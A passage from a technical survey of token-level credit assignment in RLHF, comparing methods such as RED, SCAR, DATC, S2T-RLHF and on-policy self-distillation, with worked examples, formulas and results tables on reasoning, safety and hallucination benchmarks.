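| Sum of rewards from this word on | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The RED rewards add up to −0.5, the score of the complete response, and the wrong year gets almost all of the penalty. But a reinforcement learning algorithm normally evaluates a token by the sum of the rewards from that point on, as in the last row, because an early choice can affect everything after it. "It opened in" therefore still gets a negative total, while "in Paris" no longer does because the score had already fallen.

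Each number in the last row equals the final score minus the score just before that word. The earlier score acts as a baseline, and since it depends only on the preceding text, the gradient remains unbiased. RED is also a case of potential-based shaping, with the score so far as the potential, so, as Li and colleagues show, it doesn't change the optimal policy. If PPO's value function were perfect, it would account for the shaping, and the advantages would be the same with or without RED. RED can therefore help PPO only because the value function is imperfect, especially early in training.

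RED relies on the reward model's scores for partial responses, which the model wasn't trained to give. The model produces an output at every token in a single pass, but only the last output enters the loss, so training doesn't determine what the earlier ones mean. A score of 0.2 for "It opened in" may mean that a good answer is likely to follow, as RED requires. It may instead reflect how good those three words would be as a complete answer, in which case RED would reward any word that completes a sentence and penalise any word that begins a new one.

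A reward model's score may also drop only some words after an error. If the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.5, "Paris" would get a RED reward of −0.7 and the wrong year would get zero. The sum of rewards from the year onward would still be −0.7, but so would the sums from each of the two words after it, so the sums would no longer distinguish the error from those words.

Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on three base models. In the table, the GPT-4 lead is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against its SFT starting point minus the percentage it lost.

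| Task | Base model | Reward-model score | GPT-4 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA-7B | 1.46 → 3.48 | 2.0 → 39.0 |
| Questions | LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 → 5.63 | 12.5 → 13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 → 4.50 | 6.5 → 5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 → 0.222 | 15.0 → 33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 → 1.99 | 59.5 → 57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 → 1.67 | 31.0 → 44.0 |

RED raised PPO's reward-model score in all six cases, but clearly increased its lead in GPT-4's judgments in only three. In the other three, the lead changed by 2.5 points or less.

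Part of the benefit may not depend on assigning credit to the right tokens. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, with the same standard deviation as the rewards, and adjusted the final token's reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat PPO with a single reward. They present this as robustness, but it also makes their results weak evidence that the token credits are accurate.

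Other experiments tested RED with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In all four comparisons with PPO, RED lowered the average harm score. With RLOO, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but reduced the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%, so denser rewards can improve results on one goal while worsening them on another.

### Removing words and comparing models

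RED adds words in the order the model wrote them, so a word's credit depends on what came before it. SCAR, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. For example, a response might have two sentences, where the first alone scores 0.2, the second alone scores 0.4, and both together score 1. RED would give the first sentence 0.2 and the second 0.8. SCAR would give the first sentence 0.4, the average of 0.2 (when it is added first) and 0.6 (when it is added second), and the second sentence 0.6.

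This is fairer when the parts depend on each other, but six parts already have 64 possible combinations, so the calculation has to be approximate for long responses. It can also require scoring text with gaps in the middle, which resembles a complete response even less than RED's fragments do.

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's implicit token rewards instead of scoring fragments. In theory, an implicit reward already includes the change in expected future reward, so RTO resembles RED with a different source of predictions. RTO also has the weaknesses of DPO's token rewards, which can be large where many words would fit. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general criticism and adds that the extra training stage makes the method more complicated.

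### Using the reward model's gradient

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's gradient to decide how much of GRPO's advantage each token should get. The method, DATC, scores only the complete response, then estimates how that score would change if each token's input to the reward model moved towards another token's.

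For each candidate token b, let C(b) be its estimated reward minus the average over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities p(b). If the model chose token a, its directional credit is

d = [p(a) C(a) − Σ_b p(b)² C(b)] / σ

where σ is the scale GRPO uses to normalise rewards. This is the predicted effect on the reward of making the chosen token more likely. Multiplying it by the response's advantage, A, gives the predicted benefit of GRPO's update at that position. DATC gives larger weights to positions with larger benefits:

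w_t = T × exp(A d_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(A d_s / τ)

The weights are always positive and average 1, so the response still determines whether training reinforces or penalises its tokens. The temperature τ limits the largest weight, which is 4 in the main experiments.

Suppose that after "It opened in" the model gives "1899", which is wrong, a probability of 0.6, and gives "1889" and "1901" 0.2 each. The estimated reward is +1 for the right year and −1 for each of the two wrong ones. The probability-weighted average is −0.6, so C is 1.6 for the right year and −0.4 for the wrong ones. With σ set to 1, d for "1899" is −0.144. If the response has an advantage of −1, penalising "1899" has a predicted benefit of +0.144. If d is zero for the other five words, DATC's scaling gives "1899" the maximum weight of 4 and the others 0.4 each. The training signal is then −4 at "1899" and −0.4 at every other word,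 instead of −1 at every word.

A token's credit also depends on the alternatives to it. If the model had written "1901", d would be +0.016, although that year is just as wrong. Making "1901" more likely mostly takes probability from "1899", which has the same estimated reward. DATC would therefore penalise "1901" slightly less than the harmless words around it.

Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO using the same starting models, reward models and number of sampled responses. The table shows win rates, and DATC's are averages over three runs.

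| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base after light SFT | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base after light SFT | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC's gains for Qwen3-14B-Instruct are smaller than the variation between its runs. The AlpacaEval win rates don't control for length, but longer answers don't seem to explain the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Base. Near the end of training, that model's responses averaged 498 tokens with DATC and 605 with GRPO.

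More tests on Qwen3-14B-Base kept the starting model and training settings fixed and changed only how the method assigned credit:

| Credit assignment | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every token (GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| P2T, which also uses reward-model gradients | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC weights in random order | 32.6% | 27.0% |
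| DATC without the direction of the gradient | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The random-order test keeps each response's set of weights but shuffles them among its tokens. Most studies of token weights lack this control. Shuffling lowers the AlpacaEval win rate by 17 points, to below GRPO's, so the benefit depends on which tokens get the large weights. Weighting tokens only by the size of the gradient, ignoring its direction, makes the model perform worse than it did before reinforcement learning.

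RED did poorly here but improved results under PPO, possibly because GRPO has no value function to correct misleading scores for fragments. Some reward models may also score fragments more meaningfully than others. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it shows that spreading a reward over tokens can do much worse than leaving it whole.

### Are sentences or segments a better compromise?

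*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the options between one label per token and one per response as labels at intervals of k steps. With k = 1, nearly every step has a label, and when k reaches the length of the trajectory, only the outcome does. Labels can also follow the natural units of language, which vary in length. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards* (2025), Yin and colleagues start a new segment where a language model is uncertain about the next token, so a predictable phrase stays together. They use ordinary preferences between whole responses to train a reward model that scores these segments.

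Chen and colleagues argue for dividing the reward among sentences. People usually judge whether a claim is true or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token may mean little outside its sentence. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed more on which sentences contained errors than on the exact words. Dividing a noisy score more finely than people can judge may therefore amplify the noise.

S2T-RLHF first divides the reward among sentences. It deletes one word at a time, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, from a sentence and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding change. It uses up to three such deletions per sentence to estimate which changes in meaning affect the score. A bargaining formula then gives every sentence a positive share of the total reward. A small network divides each share among the sentence's tokens, and a limit keeps any token's advantage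 from moving too far from the response's advantage.

S2T-RLHF's shares are all positive, so every sentence's reward has the same sign as the response's. If a response scores −1 and its two sentences have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, they get −0.7 and −0.3, even if the second sentence is entirely correct. S2T-RLHF can reduce the penalty on a good sentence in a bad response, but unlike RED, it can't give that sentence a positive reward.

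The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO using the same data and reward model, changing only how they divided the reward. The table gives each lead as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Division of the reward | Lead over a single reward | S2T-RLHF's lead over it, GPT-4o-mini judge | S2T-RLHF's lead over it, reward-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | | 16.5 | 11.6 |
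| Sentences only | 9.4 | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| Tokens only | 12.6 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Sentences, then tokens (S2T-RLHF) | 15.0 | | |

Dividing the reward among sentences alone beat using a single reward but didn't clearly beat dividing it among tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF, which combines sentences and tokens, led the sentence version by much more than it led the token version, while the reward model gave the opposite order. The GPT-4o-mini results are also hard to reconcile with one another, because S2T-RLHF had a larger lead over sentences than over a single reward, although sentences had beaten a single reward. Differences of a few points are therefore unreliable. S2T-RLHF won every comparison, which is better evidence for using both sentences and tokens than for sentences as the ideal unit.

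The stronger argument for sentence rewards is stability. During the first 1,000 steps, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0013 from one checkpoint to the next with sentence rewards, 0.0062 with token rewards and 0.0113 with a single reward. But the reported spread around each average is larger than the differences between the averages. Later in training, the three averages were much closer, at 0.0087, 0.0095 and 0.0111. The model moved furthest from its reference model with token rewards and stayed closest with a single reward.

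At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the normal setting, the average training reward fell below zero for two other token-level methods, SCAR and ABC, and stayed there for much of the run. ABC divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. S2T-RLHF avoided this drop. The comparison was a single illustrative run, so it shows that dividing the reward finely can fail at a high learning rate, but not how often.

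S2T-RLHF also did not consistently beat SCAR and ABC on new prompts. With a reward model as judge, it beat SCAR by 7.2 points on prompts designed to provoke toxic text but lost by 5.2 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. It beat ABC by 11.1 points on AdvBench but lost by 4.0 on ToxiGen, which tests for hateful language about minority groups.

Dividing the reward takes time that could go into sampling more responses. Each training step took 11.7 seconds with a single reward, 13.2 with ABC, 21.2 with S2T-RLHF and 27.0 with SCAR. In the time S2T-RLHF needs, ordinary PPO could take about 1.8 times as many steps. If PPO used that time to average over more responses instead, its sampling noise would fall by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same number of training steps, so their comparison doesn't show which is best for a given amount of computing time. The extra time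 matters less for DATC, which added 6 to 9% to GRPO's total computing time.

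## Can a model score its own tokens after reading a hint or a critique?

Methods that divide one score among tokens start with little information about what went wrong. A correct answer, an error message or a critique contains more, and a language model can use it to judge text it has already written. In on-policy self-distillation, the model first writes a response to the prompt alone. The same model then reads the prompt with the extra information added and recomputes the probability of every token in that response. In this second role, researchers call it a self-teacher. It writes nothing new, and the change in each token's log-probability becomes the training signal:

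d_t = log π(y_t | x, hint, earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) both proposed versions of the method in January 2026. By May, *A Brief Overview* (2026) listed follow-up work on video, multilingual reasoning and safety.

Suppose the model has written "It opened in 1899 in Paris", and the hint is that the tower opened in 1889. With invented probabilities, the scores are:

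| | It | opened | in | 1899 | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0 | +0.22 | 0 | −1.79 | −0.29 | 0 |

The wrong year gets by far the lowest score, although nobody marked it. Two other scores have little to do with quality. The score for "opened" rises because the hint contains the same word, and the score for the second "in" falls because the hint makes the model assign more probability to a correction after the wrong year.

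Hübotter and colleagues give a real example that doesn't need a corrected answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave it the feedback "Don't include n." Most tokens of the original code kept roughly the same probability. The probabilities changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range.

### One context or two

The score above is one-sided, because it compares the model with a hint to the model without one. A two-sided score compares a helpful context with a misleading one:

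d± = log π(y_t | x, helpful hint, earlier tokens) − log π(y_t | x, misleading hint, earlier tokens)

Suppose the misleading hint gives the year as 1899, and the model then assigns "1899" a probability of 0.9. The two-sided score is log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20. "Opened" now scores zero if both hints contain the word, because the effects common to both hints cancel.

Unlike a preference pair, which compares two responses to the same prompt, a two-sided score compares the same response under two contexts. The model therefore scores each token after the same earlier part of the response, and no program has to match words between two answers. However, the hints can introduce irrelevant differences of their own, since they may differ in length, wording or format as well as in correctness.

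T-REG's comparison of two prompts already gave a two-sided score, with a token reward of σ(d±) − 0.5. But its prompts contain no new facts, so unlike a hint that includes the right year, they can't correct a date the model has learned wrongly.

### When a log-ratio measures success

There is one case in which a two-sided score provably ranks tokens by how much they help. Let s be the text so far and v a possible next token. Let q₁(v) be the probability of v among responses that go on to succeed, and q₀(v) its probability among those that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

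q₁(v) = P(success | s, v) × P(v | s) / P(success | s)

and the same formula with "failure" in place of "success" gives q₀(v). Dividing one by the other cancels P(v | s), which is how often the model writes the token. Taking logarithms leaves

log [q₁(v) / q₀(v)] = logit P(success | s, v) − logit P(success | s)

where logit p means log [p / (1 − p)]. The last term is the same for every candidate token, so a higher score always means a higher chance of success. In the example below, success isn't certain after the right year or impossible after a wrong one, because later text also matters.

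| | 1889 | 1899 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success afterwards | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability among successes, q₁ | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Probability among failures, q₀ | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| log (q₁ / q₀) | +3.24 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

The two wrong years get the same score, although the model writes one three times as often as the other.

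*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this identity and explains why written hints need not satisfy it. A text labelled "helpful" doesn't make the model write as it would in its successful responses, and a misleading text doesn't reproduce its failures. For example, the model might give "1901" a probability of 0.02 with either the correct hint or the misleading hint that the tower opened in 1899. "1901" would then score zero and "1899" would score −2.20, though both are equally wrong.

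A correct ranking isn't always enough either. Suppose three tokens lead to average outcomes of 0, 1 and 2 but have scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving 0.1 of probability from the middle token to each of the other two raises the average score by 0.2, so training on the score would make this change even though it leaves the average outcome the same.

The one-sided score measures something else. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show that it can be read as a change in how strongly the text predicts the hint:

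d_t = log P(hint | x, tokens up to t) − log P(hint | x, tokens before t)

The scores in the running example add up to −1.86, so the whole response makes the hint about 0.16 times as likely as before. This assumes that the model's predictions with and without the hint come from one consistent set of probabilities, which training doesn't guarantee. Predicting the hint is the same as predicting success if the hint is simply "passed" or "failed", but if the hint is a worked solution, a token can score well just by resembling it.

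### Matching the self-teacher

The most direct use of the score is to train the model to match the self-teacher's probabilities at every position. Zhao and colleagues' method, OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), and Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) both do this. In its basic form, SDPO minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σ_t Σ_v π(v) log [π(v) / q(v)]

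Here π(v) is the probability of token v without the hint and q(v) is its probability with the hint, which the program treats as fixed. The push on a token's logit is π(v) times the difference between its score and the average score at that position. At the year, this gives:

| | 1889 | 1899 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
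| Score | +1.45 | −1.79 | −1.39 |
| Push on the logit | +0.50 | −0.44 | −0.06 |

Here the signal favours "1889", which the model never wrote, whereas a mark on "1899" would show only that the year was wrong. A version that needs less compute uses only the score of the token in the response. It would push "1899" down by 0.72 and push both other years up by 0.36, though one of them is also wrong. This single-token version agrees with full matching on average over many responses, but it is noisier. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-4B, using problems from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition. The model trained with full matching solved 84.1% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% for the single-token version.

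SDPO's hint is a successful answer to the same question, if the model has produced one, together with any error messages. On recent contest programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with only a quarter as many responses. Some of this gain came from the extra information rather than the finer signal. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one number per response, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

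How well the method works depends on how well the model can use the hint. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. The self-teacher also needs to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the model being trained, the best programming accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen self-teacher and about 50% for one that followed the model gradually.

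OPSD uses a written reference solution as the hint. It trains on one response of at most 1,024 tokens per mathematics problem, while GRPO uses eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. After 100 steps, OPSD's average accuracy on three competitions was 42.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with GRPO's best of 37.7%. For the 4B and 8B models, it was slightly below GRPO's best. OPSD leads at all three sizes only when both methods are scored at their best checkpoints.

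Yang and colleagues, whose model began to cite a reference solution it couldn't see, attribute this to training the model to match the probabilities of a self-teacher that can see the solution. Suppose half the solutions to some type of problem begin with "First" and half with "Let", and the self-teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever word its solution uses. Without the solution, a model can do no better than give each word 0.5. If training minimises the KL divergence from the self-teacher's probabilities to the model's, the loss at that word can't fall below 0.37, and each example still pushes the logit by 0.4 towards its own solution's word. These pushes cancel on average, but each problem comes with only one solution, so the model can learn to guess the solution from the problem. Yang and colleagues also tried matching only the self-teacher's most likely token, or only the model's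 own. Both versions still leaked, the first more than matching all the probabilities did.

### Adjusting a reward instead

*VASPO* (2026) describes a checker's reward and a self-teacher's probabilities as complementary signals. RLSD, Yang and colleagues' method, uses the first for the sign of each update and the second to adjust its size. If A is the response's GRPO advantage, then

w_t = exp(d_t) if A is positive, exp(−d_t) if A is negative

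token advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)]

where "clip" replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit. If the response with the wrong year has an advantage of −1, w_t for "1899" is 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, which clipping reduces to 1.2. At the start of training λ is 0.5, so the year gets an advantage of −1.1, "Paris" gets −1, and "opened", which the hint made more likely, gets −0.9.

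RLSD had the best average on five tests of reasoning about images, at 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO and 52.5% for OPSD. The weights seem too weak to explain this lead. They change each token's advantage by at most 10%, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which RLSD is ordinary GRPO. The paper's final formula leaves out λ and the upper limit on weights for penalised tokens, so the code may apply stronger weights than the published algorithm.

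A third use keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty for moving away from the self-teacher, just as other methods penalise drift from a reference model. Nguyen and colleagues show how such penalties relate to the score. If α is the weight on the score and β the weight on drift from a reference model, the best probabilities have the same form as in DPO's derivation:

π\*(v) ∝ π_ref(v) × exp(α d(v) / β)

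If the reference is the model before the hint and α equals β, the one-sided score gives exactly the self-teacher's probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 for the three years. If α is half of β, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.32 and 0.13, a compromise between the reference and the self-teacher. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it can't correct a score that favours the wrong token.

### A score that didn't recognise correct answers

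Before training on these scores, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the scores were higher for correct responses. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. Another model read each response, the reference solution and the checker's verdict, then wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. The researchers averaged the two-sided token scores over each response and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance).

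With the average score at each position subtracted, the AUC was 0.505 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.524), and 0.474 after adjusting for response length. One-sided scores were little better. In one set of responses, the total was negative for more than 99% of both the correct and the incorrect ones. Part of this is unavoidable, because the average one-sided score of the tokens a model would write is minus the KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the hint changes the model's predictions. Subtracting the average at each position removes that offset.

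The explanations contained useful information, since a separate model given the same material picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases. But the change in token probabilities didn't reflect that information. The wording of the explanations may be part of the reason, because the helpful ones hid some numerical values and the misleading ones stated theirs.

Responses may also have scored well because they matched explanations written about them. The AUC was 0.588 when the explanation came from the same response, but fell to 0.512 with masked explanations written about other responses to the same problem. A version based on correct and incorrect facts had an AUC of 0.416 overall, but 0.587 in comparisons between answers to the same problem. None of these is a dependable signal.

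Training on the scores did serious damage:

| Training signal | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 64.2% |
| Plus token scores, reduced where the model was confident | 33.9% |
| Plus token scores, with extreme values clipped | 27.5% |
| Plus token scores, with both adjustments | 30.0% |
| Plus token scores and a full drift penalty | 24.2% |
| Plus token scores and a partial drift penalty | 25.0% |

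Each method had only one training run, but the gaps of 30 to 40 percentage points are far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The models trained on token scores also finished their answers more often than the GRPO model, so cut-off answers don't explain the difference. In a related run, 57 to 71% of the total token weight fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

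Three of the five failed methods prevented the token score from reversing the sign of the outcome advantage. RLSD relies on the same safeguard, which evidently isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two tokens that contribute equally to success. With equal weights, each token gets an update of 0.125. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same sign and total, the updates are 0.225 and 0.025, so the model learns the second token much more slowly.

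A biology experiment went much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, using only the correct answer as the hint. The AUC was 0.924 with the model's thinking mode off and 0.813 with it on. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% with thinking off and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it on. The researchers recommend checking the AUC before training, which makes sense because it requires only scored responses. But the two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and loss, so they can't show how well the AUC predicts success. A high AUC may also come mostly from the few tokens that state the final answer, with little information about the reasoning before them.

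The biology experiment also had no GRPO baseline. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests on biology questions from the same source, SDPO led GRPO after one hour of training but trailed it after five. The score was therefore good enough to learn from, but there is no evidence that it was better than the outcome reward.

### Why the results disagree

Other teams have found both large gains and large losses. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) added one-sided scores to GRPO's advantages in five models, and all five did worse than with GRPO alone. *H2SD* (Cai, Ma et al., 2026) found that OPSD and RLSD both did worse than GRPO overall on logic puzzles and mathematics. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found a large gain on difficult mathematics problems. The table compares GRPO with either plain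 self-distillation or token scores added to the outcome reward.

| Study | Task | Model | GRPO | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming | Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Biology | Qwen3-8B | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| Kara and Ersoy | Hard mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7% | 30.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.7% | 42.5% |
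| Zhao and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning about images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9% | 52.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Puzzles and mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.6% | 33.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 30.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 24.2–33.9% |

Some of the gains come from cases where GRPO has little to learn from. If every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, but a self-teacher with a hint still provides a signal. Kara and Ersoy chose problems that their model usually failed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon had no variation in reward. Programming also suits the method because an error message often points to the fault.

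Self-distillation has a weakness in long mathematical reasoning. Once the model has seen a solution, it is much less likely to produce words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", because it has nothing left to search for. Shen and colleagues found that self-distillation penalised these words and rewarded connecting words that fit the known solution, but a model that must find the answer itself still needs to stop and reconsider. The same effect could explain why SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, and on one chemistry question SDPO did answer correctly in 764 tokens, while GRPO answered incorrectly in 5,549. On a competition problem, however, a model that hesitates less may miss mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

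Some evidence also suggests that the benefit isn't always specific to the problem at hand. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept much of OPSD's gain when the hint was a worked solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one. Harne and colleagues (2026) found that much of the signal fell on punctuation and common words. The model may partly be learning a style of reasoning, since in OPSD's best set-up the self-teacher has step-by-step thinking switched on and the model in training has it off.

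### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to limit the influence of style. Zhao and colleagues found that the model and its self-teacher differed far more on a few stylistic words than on mathematical ones, so they capped how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. Without the cap, the smallest model's training collapsed.

Shen, Huang and colleagues propose CREDIT, which tries to subtract the part of a token's score that isn't specific to the problem. In one programming example, "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. CREDIT keeps the response and the feedback but replaces the question with another from the same batch, then subtracts a fraction of each token's log-probability in that new context. Tokens that would be likely for any question therefore lose some of their reward. The fraction was only 0.1 in the experiments,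 so most of the generic part remained. CREDIT had the best overall results on science and tool-use tasks, but it added little where SDPO already worked well.

Kara and Ersoy replaced the reference solution in the hint with a critique written by a larger model. The critique copies the response's correct steps word for word and corrects the first wrong one. A reference solution often takes a different route or uses different notation, so even the response's correct steps lose probability. The average score on 30 test problems rose from 30.6% with reference solutions to 35.8% with critiques, a difference of 19 answers out of 360. They chose the best checkpoint using the same test problems, so the true gain may be smaller.

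The critique works much like the minimal revisions in FIGA's training data. Because the model tends to copy text from its prompt, tokens that the critique kept become more likely and those it replaced become less likely, without a program to align the two texts. The effect depends on this copying, since the tokens of a step scored negatively when the critique only stated that the step was correct. Too much copying is also harmful. SDPO's programming accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5% when the self-teacher's prompt included the whole failed attempt.

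H²SD, Cai and colleagues' method, treats correct and incorrect responses differently. For a correct response, the self-teacher sees that response with an instruction to rephrase it, and its probabilities only adjust the size of the reward-based updates, as in RLSD. For an incorrect one, the model learns to match a self-teacher that has seen a hint from a stronger model. H²SD's average accuracy was 50.1% on the larger of two models, where GRPO's was 36.6%, and 36.5% on the smaller one, where GRPO's was 27.2%. OPSD and RLSD used the same hints, so the hints can't explain H²SD's lead over those methods. Nearly all of the gain over GRPO came from Sudoku and maze puzzles, and the gain on mathematics was only 0.7 points for each model.

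The most surprising repair reverses the score. AntiSD, from Shen, Cheng and colleagues, adds a reward for tokens that the solution makes less likely:

added advantage = −(λ / 2) × log [(1 + exp(d_t)) / 2]

The program switches this term off when the self-teacher's predictions become too certain. AntiSD beat GRPO on all five models, by between 2.1 and 11.5 points on average across mathematics tests. These gains show that the score contains useful information, but also that its sign isn't a reliable measure of quality. In the running example, AntiSD would add 0.27λ to the advantage of "1899", the wrong year, and the outcome reward would have to outweigh that bonus. Reversing the score makes sense when the tokens that a hint makes less likely are mostly second thoughts, but not when they are factual errors.

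## Do token-level signals make models more truthful and safer?

Most comparisons so far used general benchmarks or reasoning tests. Only a few results, such as FIGA's gain on TruthfulQA and the loss of refusals under DPO, directly concern truthfulness or safety. For these behaviours, it matters whether the fault lies in particular words. A wrong date is a single-word error, but a response that flatters the user or leaves out a danger may contain no word that is wrong on its own.

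### Why false details are local

A model hallucinates when it states something that the facts, or the documents and images in its prompt, don't support. The rest of the sentence is often correct. For example, any year reads fluently after "It opened in", so the model can give the wrong year without changing any other words.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured how local these errors are in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were false. But for 94.7% of the questions, at least one of the model's eight answers contained a false detail.

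Response-level reinforcement learning handles this pattern poorly. If all eight answers contain a false detail, the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. If seven pass and one fails, every token in the failed answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, even though most of those tokens are correct.

### Correcting descriptions of images

Early evidence came from models that describe images. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) collected human corrections to the false parts of 1,400 responses. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Nonexistent or wrong objects made up 41% of the errors, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 16.5%.

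The researchers trained on the original and corrected responses with a version of DPO that gives changed tokens γ times the weight of unchanged ones:

score(y) = [Σ_unchanged log π(y_t) + γ Σ_changed log π(y_t)] / (n_unchanged + γ n_changed)

Here n is the number of tokens of each kind. If the only change in a six-word response is from "1899" to "1889" and γ is 5, the year gets half the total weight instead of a sixth.

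The original model, Muffin, mentioned a nonexistent object in 50.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.2% after all of the training. The corrected text and an earlier round of fine-tuning explain most of this fall, and the weighted loss probably contributed little. In the earlier round, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on human-labelled questions about images. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 21.5% for that version, and 13.1% after plain DPO on about 5,000 pairs from the same project. Plain DPO used more data than the weighted training, so weighting may have made learning more efficient.

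CHiP adds three terms to ordinary DPO. The first gives extra weight to changed segments, as RLHF-V does. The second is TDPO's measure of drift at each token, which doesn't identify wrong words. The third trains the model to assign the chosen response a higher probability with the real image than with a degraded copy. The table shows hallucination rates for the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 on image descriptions and on questions about images.

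| Training | False objects in descriptions | Hallucinations in answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 43.8% |
| DPO with the image term | 9.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO with the segment and token terms | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| DPO with the image and token terms | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| DPO with the image and segment terms | 6.1% | 40.8% |
| All terms (CHiP) | 4.9% | 39.6% |

Without the image term, the finer text signals lowered the first rate by only 1.8 points. That is five or six of the test's 300 descriptions, so the drop could be chance. With the image term, the same signals halved the rate, and the segment term had a larger effect than the token term. Identifying which words changed seems to have helped most when training also made the model use the image.

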